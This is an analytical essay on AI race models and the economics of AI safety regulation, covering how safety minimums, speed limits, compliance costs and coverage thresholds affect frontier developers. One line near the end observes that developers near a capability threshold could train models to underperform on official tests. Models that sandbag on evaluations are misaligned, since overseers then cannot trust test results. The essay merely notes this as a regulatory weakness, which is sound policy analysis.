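The race would be less dangerous if the winner shared the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits. The losers then mind losing less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the developers pledge half the prize, and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effect is the same as reducing a maximum enmity of 1 to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32, a much smaller improvement than a minimum that developers obey would bring.

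In this model, safety is subtracted directly from a team's score, so a team can change its speed only by changing its safety. A law that fixes safety therefore leaves a team no way to change its speed. A real developer could do all the required testing and then try to make up the time by buying more chips. Capturing that possibility requires a model where speed is a separate choice, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does.

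### When unsafe development spreads

Teams in the Armstrong model work out their best move, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assumed that developers copy whoever is doing well. In their computer model, a population of developers race in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed $s$ (here $s$ is not the safety level). Both earn something from the market in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability $p$ of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

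In a short race the prize matters so much that one can ignore the rest. The model measures payoffs per round, so a developer that finishes sooner earns more per round. Count the prize as 1 for a race at speed 1. Two safe developers then get ½ each. Two unsafe ones also share the prize, but they reach it $s$ times faster and keep it with probability $1 - p$, so each gets $s(1-p)/2$. All developers are better off being safe if

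$$\tfrac{1}{2} > \tfrac{s(1-p)}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \tfrac{1}{s}.$$

An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, so it gets $s(1-p)$ and its rival gets nothing. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation if it pays better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 0 > s(1-p) + \tfrac{s(1-p)}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \tfrac{1}{3s}.$$

Between these two values of $p$, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off with safe development. If skipping safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, this range runs from 33 to 78 percent. With five developers in each race, the upper end rises to 94 percent because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

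At a disaster risk of 60 percent, the payoffs to a developer are these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is the same dilemma that companies A and B faced. That changes above 67 percent, because a developer with a safe rival then does better by staying safe. At 70 percent, for instance, it would get 0.5 by being safe and 0.45 by being unsafe. Below 78 percent, though, unsafe behaviour still spreads because a safe developer loses so much if its rival is unsafe. So between 67 and 78 percent, reassurance that the rival will be safe might be enough to keep a developer safe.

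Han and colleagues also tried a simple penalty, in which an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its earnings for that round. This made no difference in a short race. With their figures, the prize is worth 100 per round and the whole market only 4, so losing a round's earnings matters little compared with the prize. The penalty worked much better in a long race, where the prize is remote and developers care mainly about what they earn along the way.

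Slowing the offender down is more effective. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a second model, in which safe developers can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but also slow themselves down by doing so. Strong enough sanctions reduced unsafe behaviour within the band even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Competitors imposed these penalties, but the result suggests that a regulator should consider delaying an AI model's release as well as fining its developer.

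In this model, penalties do harm when the disaster risk is under 33 percent. Below that level, developers earn more on average if they all skip safety, because the gains from extra speed outweigh the losses from occasional disasters. Cheap and effective sanctions still push them towards safety, which suppresses useful innovation. Rewards for safe developers didn't have this effect. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that the effect also disappears if only developers that have voluntarily committed to safety can be punished for unsafe behaviour.

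### Testing the assumptions

The warning about useful innovation depends on ignoring harm to the public. Han and colleagues define "social welfare" as the average payoff of the developers, and in their model a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. They also tested a version in which it hurts the safe rival too, and the band stayed the same in a short race. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race, which is the usual reason for AI safety law.

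Suppose a disaster costs outsiders $h$ times the value of the prize. Adding that loss to the comparison moves the lower end of the band from $1 - 1/s$ to

$$\frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + h}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the lower end of the range falls from 33 percent to 17 percent if outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, and to 3 percent if they lose ten times as much. The upper end stays the same because developers still ignore the harm to others when they decide whom to copy. The 33 percent figure is therefore no argument against penalties for catastrophic risks, though it is a better argument against heavy penalties where the developer bears nearly all the damage from a failure.

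Both models also assume that a single winner takes the main prize, so they overstate the gain from skimping on safety if several AI companies can succeed at once. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition among the businesses that buy access to a model generally increases safety spending, because those businesses bear some of the losses when the model is unsafe and will pay more for a safer one if they can tell that it is safer.

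The imitation model lets any developer race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead models networks in which a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common in these networks, and the need for regulation shrank. On a regular grid, where every developer had the same number of rivals, almost nothing changed. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the original assumption, so the result for uneven networks probably shouldn't reassure a regulator much.

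*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that researchers have made few attempts to quantify how regulation would affect AI development. It criticizes existing models for ignoring social context, such as users' expectations, and argues that AI companies need not end up in a race if institutions favour cooperation.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played a race much like the one in the imitation model, in pairs and for money-like points. Unsafe play was one and a half times as fast and earned more points each round, but it added to the player's risk of losing everything after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The original model predicts a switch from unsafe to safe behaviour at 78 percent, so players should have been far more careful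 at 90 percent than at 60, but the experiment found no significant difference. A revised model with more random behaviour fits the results better.

The best predictor of whether players would choose the unsafe option was whether their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons and warn that they don't prove cause and effect. Online volunteers playing a short game also may not behave like executives advised by lawyers. But if AI companies react in a similar way, a regulator may achieve more by catching the first cheat quickly than by raising a fine that is already large.

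## Testing whether equal safety costs slow the race

Suppose the penalties work, and Bores's companies A and B both test for six months. Neither can get ahead by testing less, but whichever launches first still gets the customers, so both still have a reason to race. Company A can legally make up the time by buying more chips or diverting some from serving customers.

How much it matters whether the race slows depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from AI systems released with too little testing, a minimum safety standard addresses it directly, and it matters less that companies hurry between tests. But if AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it, every developer could meet the standard while the risk stayed high. The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Han and colleagues can't be used to distinguish these cases, because developers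 in them gain speed only by giving up safety.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a preprint from November. Gan describes the paper's inputs as illustrative.

### A race where speed is a separate choice

Three developers race through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, research gets 50 percent, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months.

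Halving the share of computing power that a developer spends on research, from 50 to 25 percent, delays its finish only from 18 months to 22.1 months. The delay is limited because the developer's total computing power still doubles every six months, and because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace.

A developer creates danger both by having a powerful model in use and by training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive, though it also means spending longer at each level of capability. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is

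$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

At full speed, $H$ is about 1.39, so the risk is 75 percent. The hazard is shared because a catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the value of all three.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning but does not guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. Every developer that survives keeps some value even if it loses.

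### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Suppose one of $N$ developers considers finishing a month later while its rivals keep their pace. Let $V$, which Gan calls the value of a month, be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all $N$ took an extra month. If just one waits, the hazard falls by only $V/N$.

The developer also loses something by waiting. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate $r$, and its chance of winning the prize falls. With $\kappa$ for how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, a developer level with its rivals loses

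$$\kappa \cdot \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

of its chance for each month of delay. With $\kappa = 0.075$ and three developers, that is about 1.7 percentage points. If $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, the loss comes to $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ of what the developer expects to receive. It therefore accepts the month only if

$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

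With $r$ at 0.25 percent a month and $\pi$ at one half, the hurdle is

$$3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\% \times 2 \times 0.5 = 8.25\%,$$

or 8.3 percent a month, as Gan rounds it. One more month of delay would have to lower cumulative hazard by 0.083 before a racing developer would take it.

When a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, they all finish later, so none loses ground to the others, and they count the whole reduction in hazard. They then accept another month of delay whenever $V$ is at least $r$, or 0.25 percent, which is one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

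The research share that maximizes the developers' joint payoff is then 0.06 percent. At that share, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the risk falls from 75 percent to 5.8 percent. A rule that set this share would nearly halt capability research, and few legislators would vote for it. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

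The hurdle contains no term for the cost of safety, so making every developer pay more for safety does not change the reward for finishing early.

### Raising everyone's safety share

Gan tested whether equal safety costs slow the race by making all three developers devote more of their computing power to safety. In the first test, the developers chose their own research shares. In the second, a common rule set those shares too.

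| Safety share of every developer | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk if a common rule also sets research shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold safety minimum lowers the risk by 21 points, but the developers also move from 50 to 75 percent research. With more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less hazard, so waiting benefits them less, while the hurdle for waiting stays at 8.3 percent.

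By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the developers had kept research at 50 percent. Hurrying therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the minimum's benefit. The resulting risk of 53.6 percent is still not far above the 47 percent that a year's delay for everyone would achieve. The gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent is large mainly because the unlimited speed rule is so severe.

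The last row is odder, because developers that spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on research have nothing left for customers. Gan counts only what developers receive at the end of the race, not revenue along the way, so a developer free to choose would move its customers' computing power into safety. Developers in the model therefore have no temptation to skimp on safety, which is the problem a safety minimum is supposed to solve. A real company would have to give up revenue or research to do the extra safety computing, and a high minimum might slow it down a little. It is believable that companies would hurry in other ways, but the jump to 75 percent research probably exaggerates how much.

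### One developer's restraint and the Accord

If only one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A milder cut by one developer achieves about the same share of the reduction. If it cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did the same.

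Rivals might also respond by speeding up. For small changes in a three-developer race, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the ratio is exactly three, so the model can't be used to predict whether rivals would speed up or slow down in response to a small change, such as the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try alone.

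Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The Accord's controls and audits might increase safety effort or make it more productive, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. Turning the Accord into law would make its promises binding but still let each company choose its speed. The same reasoning applies to the three state laws, since a company can follow its safety plan and still develop quickly. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, and they could be valuable even if they don't slow the race.

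The number of competitors has a larger effect than the Accord is likely to have. With two developers, the racing share falls to 11 percent and the risk falls to 53 percent, almost the same as with the fivefold safety minimum. With four, research rises to 95 percent and the risk rises to 81 percent.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, calculated that $V$ would then be 8.3 percent, and chose $\kappa$ to make the hurdle match. The 8.3 percent is therefore not a measurement of how any company behaves. The exercise does show that impatience and the shared hazard, which add up to only 0.75 percent, cannot explain a race that fast. In this model, the only other possible explanation is the contest for first place.

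The 18-month and 75 percent figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from a worked example it published. Gan reran the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The hurdle fell to 1.7 percent a month, still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. Racing carried a 25 percent risk, compared with 3.8 percent under the common rule.

The contest also mattered less at the lower risk. Removing it first closed 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent at the higher baseline risk. Removing it after developers already counted all the danger they created closed 20 percent of the gap, compared with 39 percent in the baseline. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap at the lower risk and 65 percent at the higher one. If catastrophe is fairly unlikely, then, more of the gap comes from developers ignoring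 the danger they create for one another.

The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because developers would then put more than half their computing power into research even without competition. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, though those answers don't assume such a rapid takeoff.

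Much also depends on whether safety knowledge grows steadily over time, even when capabilities advance slowly. If safety researchers can learn little without studying the newest models, slowing down achieves less. If they can learn nothing without them, delay only prolongs exposure to risk, and even a rule that applied to all developers would not slow them down.

### When developers slow down without a rule

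Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. Real companies watch each other and can change course, which might let them slow down together without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety advances by itself at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety can handle.

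Write $\alpha$ for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and $\beta$ for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk of running ahead of safety is constant, two cutoffs decide what the firms do:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\alpha.$$

For example, suppose that a year at top speed raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year.

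- If the disaster risk is below 5 percent, the firms won't keep to the safe pace, and both earn more by racing together.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, each firm will keep to the safe pace if it expects the other to, but each will also race if it expects a race.
- Above 10 percent, endless racing can't sustain itself, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, a law could work like the hockey league's helmet rule. It would get both firms to start pacing, and fear of setting off another race would help keep them pacing. In the low range, the law would need permanent enforcement. It would also cost the firms money, so only preventing harm to the public could justify it.

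Faster safety progress makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If safety advances at three quarters of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. In Gan's model, more safety makes developers race harder. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a completely safe pace exists, and faster safety progress lets a firm keep to it while giving up less. Gan assumes that no pace is completely safe, so more safety makes hurrying less dangerous. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether anyone can tell how capable a model can safely be. Current testing is unreliable, which suggests that nobody can yet.

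Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's models only after a delay, one can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the invented figures above and a discount rate of 12 percent a year, the firms could keep pacing with a delay of up to three years if the disaster risk is 6 percent, but only up to about three and a half months if it is 5.1 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that placing outside evaluators in the companies would shorten the delay.

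In the Armstrong model, by contrast, knowing one another's capabilities made the teams less careful. But those teams chose once and could not respond to what they later saw, whereas AI companies can. The newer result is therefore probably the better guide, at least where a company would notice a rival's progress in time to respond.

#### If nobody can see that a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a starker choice, where each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing more advanced technology, not from using what already exists. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, competition can't push them past the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival had already frozen its technology. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

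When the news arrives late, the first firm to stop falls behind and remains exposed to the danger its rival is still creating. If the news is slow enough, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. In the main numerical example, this would take an average delay of more than 15 years, if the unit of time is a year. Delays of a few weeks or months would not be enough by themselves to cause endless racing in that example.

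Shorter delays matter more if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh find that a little more transparency can then do harm. In one of their examples, each firm thinks the other has only about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If the time unit is again read as a year, the firms can still stop together when news of a stop takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can no longer do so, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, one firm can stop first.

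A law could replace some of this trust, since a company would no longer have to guess whether its rival is willing to stop. The law should bind both companies from the same date, so that neither waits for the other. Inspectors also need to report breaches quickly, because slow inspections may encourage companies to wait and see.

### What people did in a racing game

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a racing game that gives some evidence on how people respond to rivals. Unsafe steps were faster but added to a player's risk of losing everything. In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose safe steps and 2 if both chose unsafe ones. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

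The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winning or tied player's risk was the share of rounds they had played unsafely multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance, and the main ones failed. Players chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. A player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The 10 percent group was added later, after players did not behave as the researchers' model predicted. Players in that group chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time.

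An exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions found that players copy unsafe rivals. Among players who had just played safely and were roughly level with their opponent, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

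The evidence that falling behind increases risk-taking is weaker, even though the paper is named after this effect. Players who had just played safely took more risk when they were behind, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for each player's first choice. For players who had just played unsafely, the estimates suggest slightly less risk-taking when behind.

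The scoring shows why a rule that binds the rival might help. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always play safely get 59 points each, while two who never do can expect about 7 each. But if one always plays safely, the other can win the whole prize by playing a single unsafe round, with a risk of only 10 percent and an expected score of about 99. Both would do well under a rule that made them play safely, though each would do even better if the rule bound only the other. If companies also copy each other's unsafe moves, a rule that prevents the first such move may prevent several more.

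However, no group in the experiment played under such a rule, so this is an inference from how people behaved without one. The game also can't show whether equal safety costs would slow a real race. As in the Armstrong model, players chose safety and speed together in a single choice, so two players required to play safely would always have tied.

### Telling a rule on safety effort from a rule on speed

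A legislator can classify a proposed rule by asking whether a developer could use more chips or staff to make up the delay the rule causes. If so, the rule mainly governs safety effort; otherwise, it limits speed.

| Rule | Can a developer buy the time back? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a safety plan, with audits | Yes | Harder to cut promised safety work |
| Spend a minimum share of computing power on safety | Yes, with more chips or by serving fewer customers | More safety knowledge at each level of capability |
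| Test for six months before release | Not the testing time, but it can train the next model meanwhile | Later releases, with research continuing |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one | Not the wait, but it can hurry the rest of the work | Slower research |
| Keep research below a set share of computing power | Yes, with more chips | Slower research if computing power is also limited |
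| Keep research below a set amount of computing power | Only with more efficient methods | Slower research |

The common rule in Gan's model limits the share of computing power that each developer can use for research. The rule works there because every developer's computing power grows at the same fixed rate. In practice, a company could double its chips and do twice as much research within the same percentage, so a legislator who wanted to copy the result would do better to limit the amount of computing power used for research.

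A speed rule also needs stricter enforcement. Under Gan's common rule, developers slow down until another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, but each developer acting alone would accept another month only if it were worth 8.3 percent, so any of them would gain by secretly speeding up. For the same reason, a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold, and companies that negotiated one among themselves might also face antitrust problems.

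A safety minimum reduces risk most where no rule limits speed. In the baseline, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk by 21 points if developers can race freely, but by less than 2 points if a common rule has already slowed them. No law now limits how fast frontier developers may go, and a legislator who can't get such a limit passed has more reason to set a high safety minimum.

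## Finding out who pays more under the same rule

A high safety minimum gives every developer the same duties, but those duties can cost one developer far more than another. Some costs are fixed for the whole company, such as a safety team, a yearly audit and reports to the regulator. Others, such as testing and documentation, recur with each new model. The cost of delay depends on how much income a developer loses and how much it has to keep spending while it waits.

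Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If staff, audits and reporting cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion and 4 percent for one that brings in $500 million. The main duties of the American state laws begin at $500 million in revenue.

The effects of delay are harder to compare. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the developer with $40 billion in revenue $300 million, or 0.75 percent of that revenue. A startup with no sales loses no revenue, but a delay can still put it out of business, while the large developer survives a much larger loss. If the startup has $240 million from investors and spends $40 million a month on salaries and rented chips, a six-month wait before release uses up all its money.

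### Published estimates

The $20 million figure is invented, and the few published estimates are much lower.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in computing. With outside testing and paperwork, the estimated total was about €0.8 million for that model and €1.4 million for one trained with $10^{26}$ operations. The larger model needs 33 times the investment, so compliance costs equal 0.07 percent of the investment in it, compared with 1.34 percent for the smaller model.

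The Future Society wanted strict rules, and its percentages look small partly because it counted the full price of buying the chips. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the California law, estimates a much lower cost for a training run at that draft's threshold, "high tens of millions of dollars". A company that rented chips for one $80 million run and paid the same €1.4 million would spend about 2 percent of its training budget on compliance.

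The US government has estimated how much work reporting alone would take. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of powerful models report every quarter on their training plans, security and test results (Federal Register, 2024). *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) notes that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. Trade groups said the department's figure was far too low, and the head of a crypto payments company put the yearly cost at $570,000 to $815,500. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, whose estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours and are no more reliable than the department's.

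| Estimate | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $40 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, all fixed costs | $20 million a year | 4% | 0.05% |
| Testing and documenting one very large model (The Future Society) | about €1.4 million | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| Quarterly reports, official hours at a lawyer's wage | about $33,500 a year | 0.007% | under 0.0001% |
| Quarterly reports, highest business estimate | $815,500 a year | 0.16% | 0.002% |
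| Starting costs for one "high-risk" AI system in the EU | about $600,000 | 0.12% | 0.0015% |

The last row is a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports it along with a further $100,000 a year. The estimate covers systems for sensitive uses, not frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice gives no figure for frontier models and says only that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

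Small companies may also pay more for each hour of the same work. California's economists assumed that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in all. Rinehart calculates that a business without suitable staff would pay consultants $17,760 for the same work.

Even so, reporting and basic testing would be a minor expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue. None of these estimates includes delay, and a one-month delay could cost the $40 billion developer well over a hundred times as much as testing and documenting a very large model. Legislators worried about unequal burdens should therefore focus less on the amount of paperwork and more on waiting periods.

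### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

A company gains from a costly rule if the rule hurts its rivals enough that the company can raise its prices or win their customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms supply some of the demand at any given price, and the dominant firm supplies the rest, which is its residual demand. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they supply less, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if this price rise is larger than the increase in its own average cost:

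$$\frac{\Delta MC_r}{1 + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}} > \Delta AC_d.$$

Here $\Delta MC_r$ is the increase in the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, $\Delta AC_d$ is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and $\sigma$ is the dominant firm's market share. Customers' sensitivity to price is $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon_s$ measures how readily the rivals expand output when the price rises.

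Suppose a leading AI developer has 60 percent of the market, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_s = 1.25$. The denominator is then 2, so a rule that adds a dollar to the rivals' cost per unit lets the leader charge 50 cents more. If the rule costs the leader 10 cents per unit, the leader gains 40 cents per unit. But if customers were 20 times as sensitive to price, perhaps because they could switch to models outside the rule, the price would rise by less than 5 cents and the leader would be worse off.

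Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. In a price war, by contrast, the firm would have to sell at a loss.

Unlike the dollar per unit in this example, a yearly audit doesn't change what a developer pays to answer one more query, so it has no direct effect on prices. It helps the leader only if a rival closes or a newcomer stays away. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the theory to lobbying and called burdening newcomers a "better buy" than burdening established firms. An established company will fight a harmful rule because it has already sunk money into the industry, while a company that hasn't entered yet has less to lose and may not even exist. So legislators are unlikely to hear much from the businesses that a fixed cost would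 keep out.

A safety check that runs on every query raises the cost of each use. If all developers have to run it, they will probably all charge more, and customers will pay for much of the safety work. Salop and colleagues show that every group of firms can gain from such a cost increase if the cost of the last units sold rises by more than the average cost does.

They also warn against treating the theory as proof of bad intent, because a rule can increase an industry's profits and help consumers too. The theory is more useful for ruling out a motive of raising rivals' costs than for proving one. If a rule could not plausibly both raise rivals' costs and let the company profit, the company must have had some other reason for supporting it.

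### Leading, smaller and open-weight developers

Leading AI developers already do much of the testing that lawmakers propose, so a rule that requires it adds little to their costs. In September 2026, critics close to the White House accused these developers of lobbying for rules that would raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The accusation doesn't fit OpenAI's request that month very well, because OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models, which would leave smaller competitors with no added compliance costs if they were exempt.

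But OpenAI also wanted the rules to depend on a model's capabilities rather than the company's size. A startup whose model caught up with the leaders would face all the duties at once, however little money it had, and this is the competitor a leader would most like to slow down. The public also has good reason to want a dangerous model tested, whoever made it. Legislators can protect the startup without exempting its model from the tests, either by providing public money for its first audits or by charging a fee that rises with revenue.

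Publishers of open-weight models can't recover a safety cost by charging every user, since anyone can run the model without paying them. They also can't monitor those users or withdraw the model after a dangerous flaw appears. This makes it impossible for them to meet a duty to watch for misuse, which is a routine expense for a company that runs its model on its own servers. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to the American reporting rule partly because open-source projects don't fit ordinary ideas of who owns and possesses a model.

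The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this. Its transparency chapter exempts open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, according to interface, a European think tank. Small projects therefore avoid some paperwork, but open frontier models are still covered. For those models, a legislator could require more testing before release instead of monitoring afterward. The extra testing might cost the publisher more than monitoring costs its closed rivals, but an open release is also riskier because nobody can undo it.

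### What a minimum does to entry and quality

Evidence from American child care suggests that a minimum standard can improve a service while driving suppliers out. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao (2011) followed child care centres and local markets over time as states changed their rules. Stricter regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer areas.

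So parents in poorer areas were more likely to lose a centre and less likely to get better care. If AI safety rules worked the same way, they would do the most harm to customers who rely on the cheapest models and the most good to those who could already afford a better one.

The comparison with child care is limited because a rule requiring more staff for each group of children costs a centre more as it grows, whereas an AI audit costs about the same however many customers the developer has. Child care is also local, so a closure can leave families with no centre nearby. AI models are available almost everywhere, so losing one developer wouldn't leave a town without AI, though it would matter more for competition because so few developers are at the frontier.

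### Deciding which developers to cover

Exempting small developers protects them from fixed costs, but it requires the law to set a size threshold, and any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it.

#### Training compute

A developer can predict how much computing power it will use, so it knows before training whether the law will apply. A computing threshold also exempts most businesses without much money. Training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

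A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Models of this type improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing they use then.

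Even the total computing used in training is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. Two states could answer differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered. Companies near the threshold would choose whichever counting method kept them below it, and regulators would have to spend time checking the calculations.

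#### Revenue

Revenue is easier to check, but a revenue threshold, like those in the state laws, leaves out well-funded startups that have sold little. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that California's revenue threshold could cover different companies than the computing-cost threshold then in New York's bill.

A revenue line can also discourage growth. Suppose that a developer keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit and must pay $20 million a year in fixed costs once it passes $500 million. At $500 million it earns $100 million. To earn more than that under the law, it needs revenue above $600 million, because

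$$0.2 \times 600 - 20 = 100.$$

Until the company expects to exceed $600 million, it does better by holding back sales. With compliance costs of $2 million, which is closer to the published estimates, the gap shrinks to $10 million and few companies would hold back sales. A high waiting-period cost at the same threshold would give them a reason to do so again.

#### Measured capability

A test of what a model can do is the most direct measure of the danger the law is meant to prevent. ITIF prefers it to a compute threshold and wants the cutoff to change as AI improves. But there is still no reliable way to measure many dangerous capabilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts don't agree on which ones matter. They also expect dangerous properties to appear during training, when such properties are hardest to assess.

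If a law applies only above a capability threshold, developers have to test their models to find out whether they are covered, so even some exempt developers bear a fixed cost. A developer close to the threshold has an incentive to test less thoroughly, or to train its model to do badly on the official test.

#### The company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They think five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. Covering the whole company would include its unreleased models and risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

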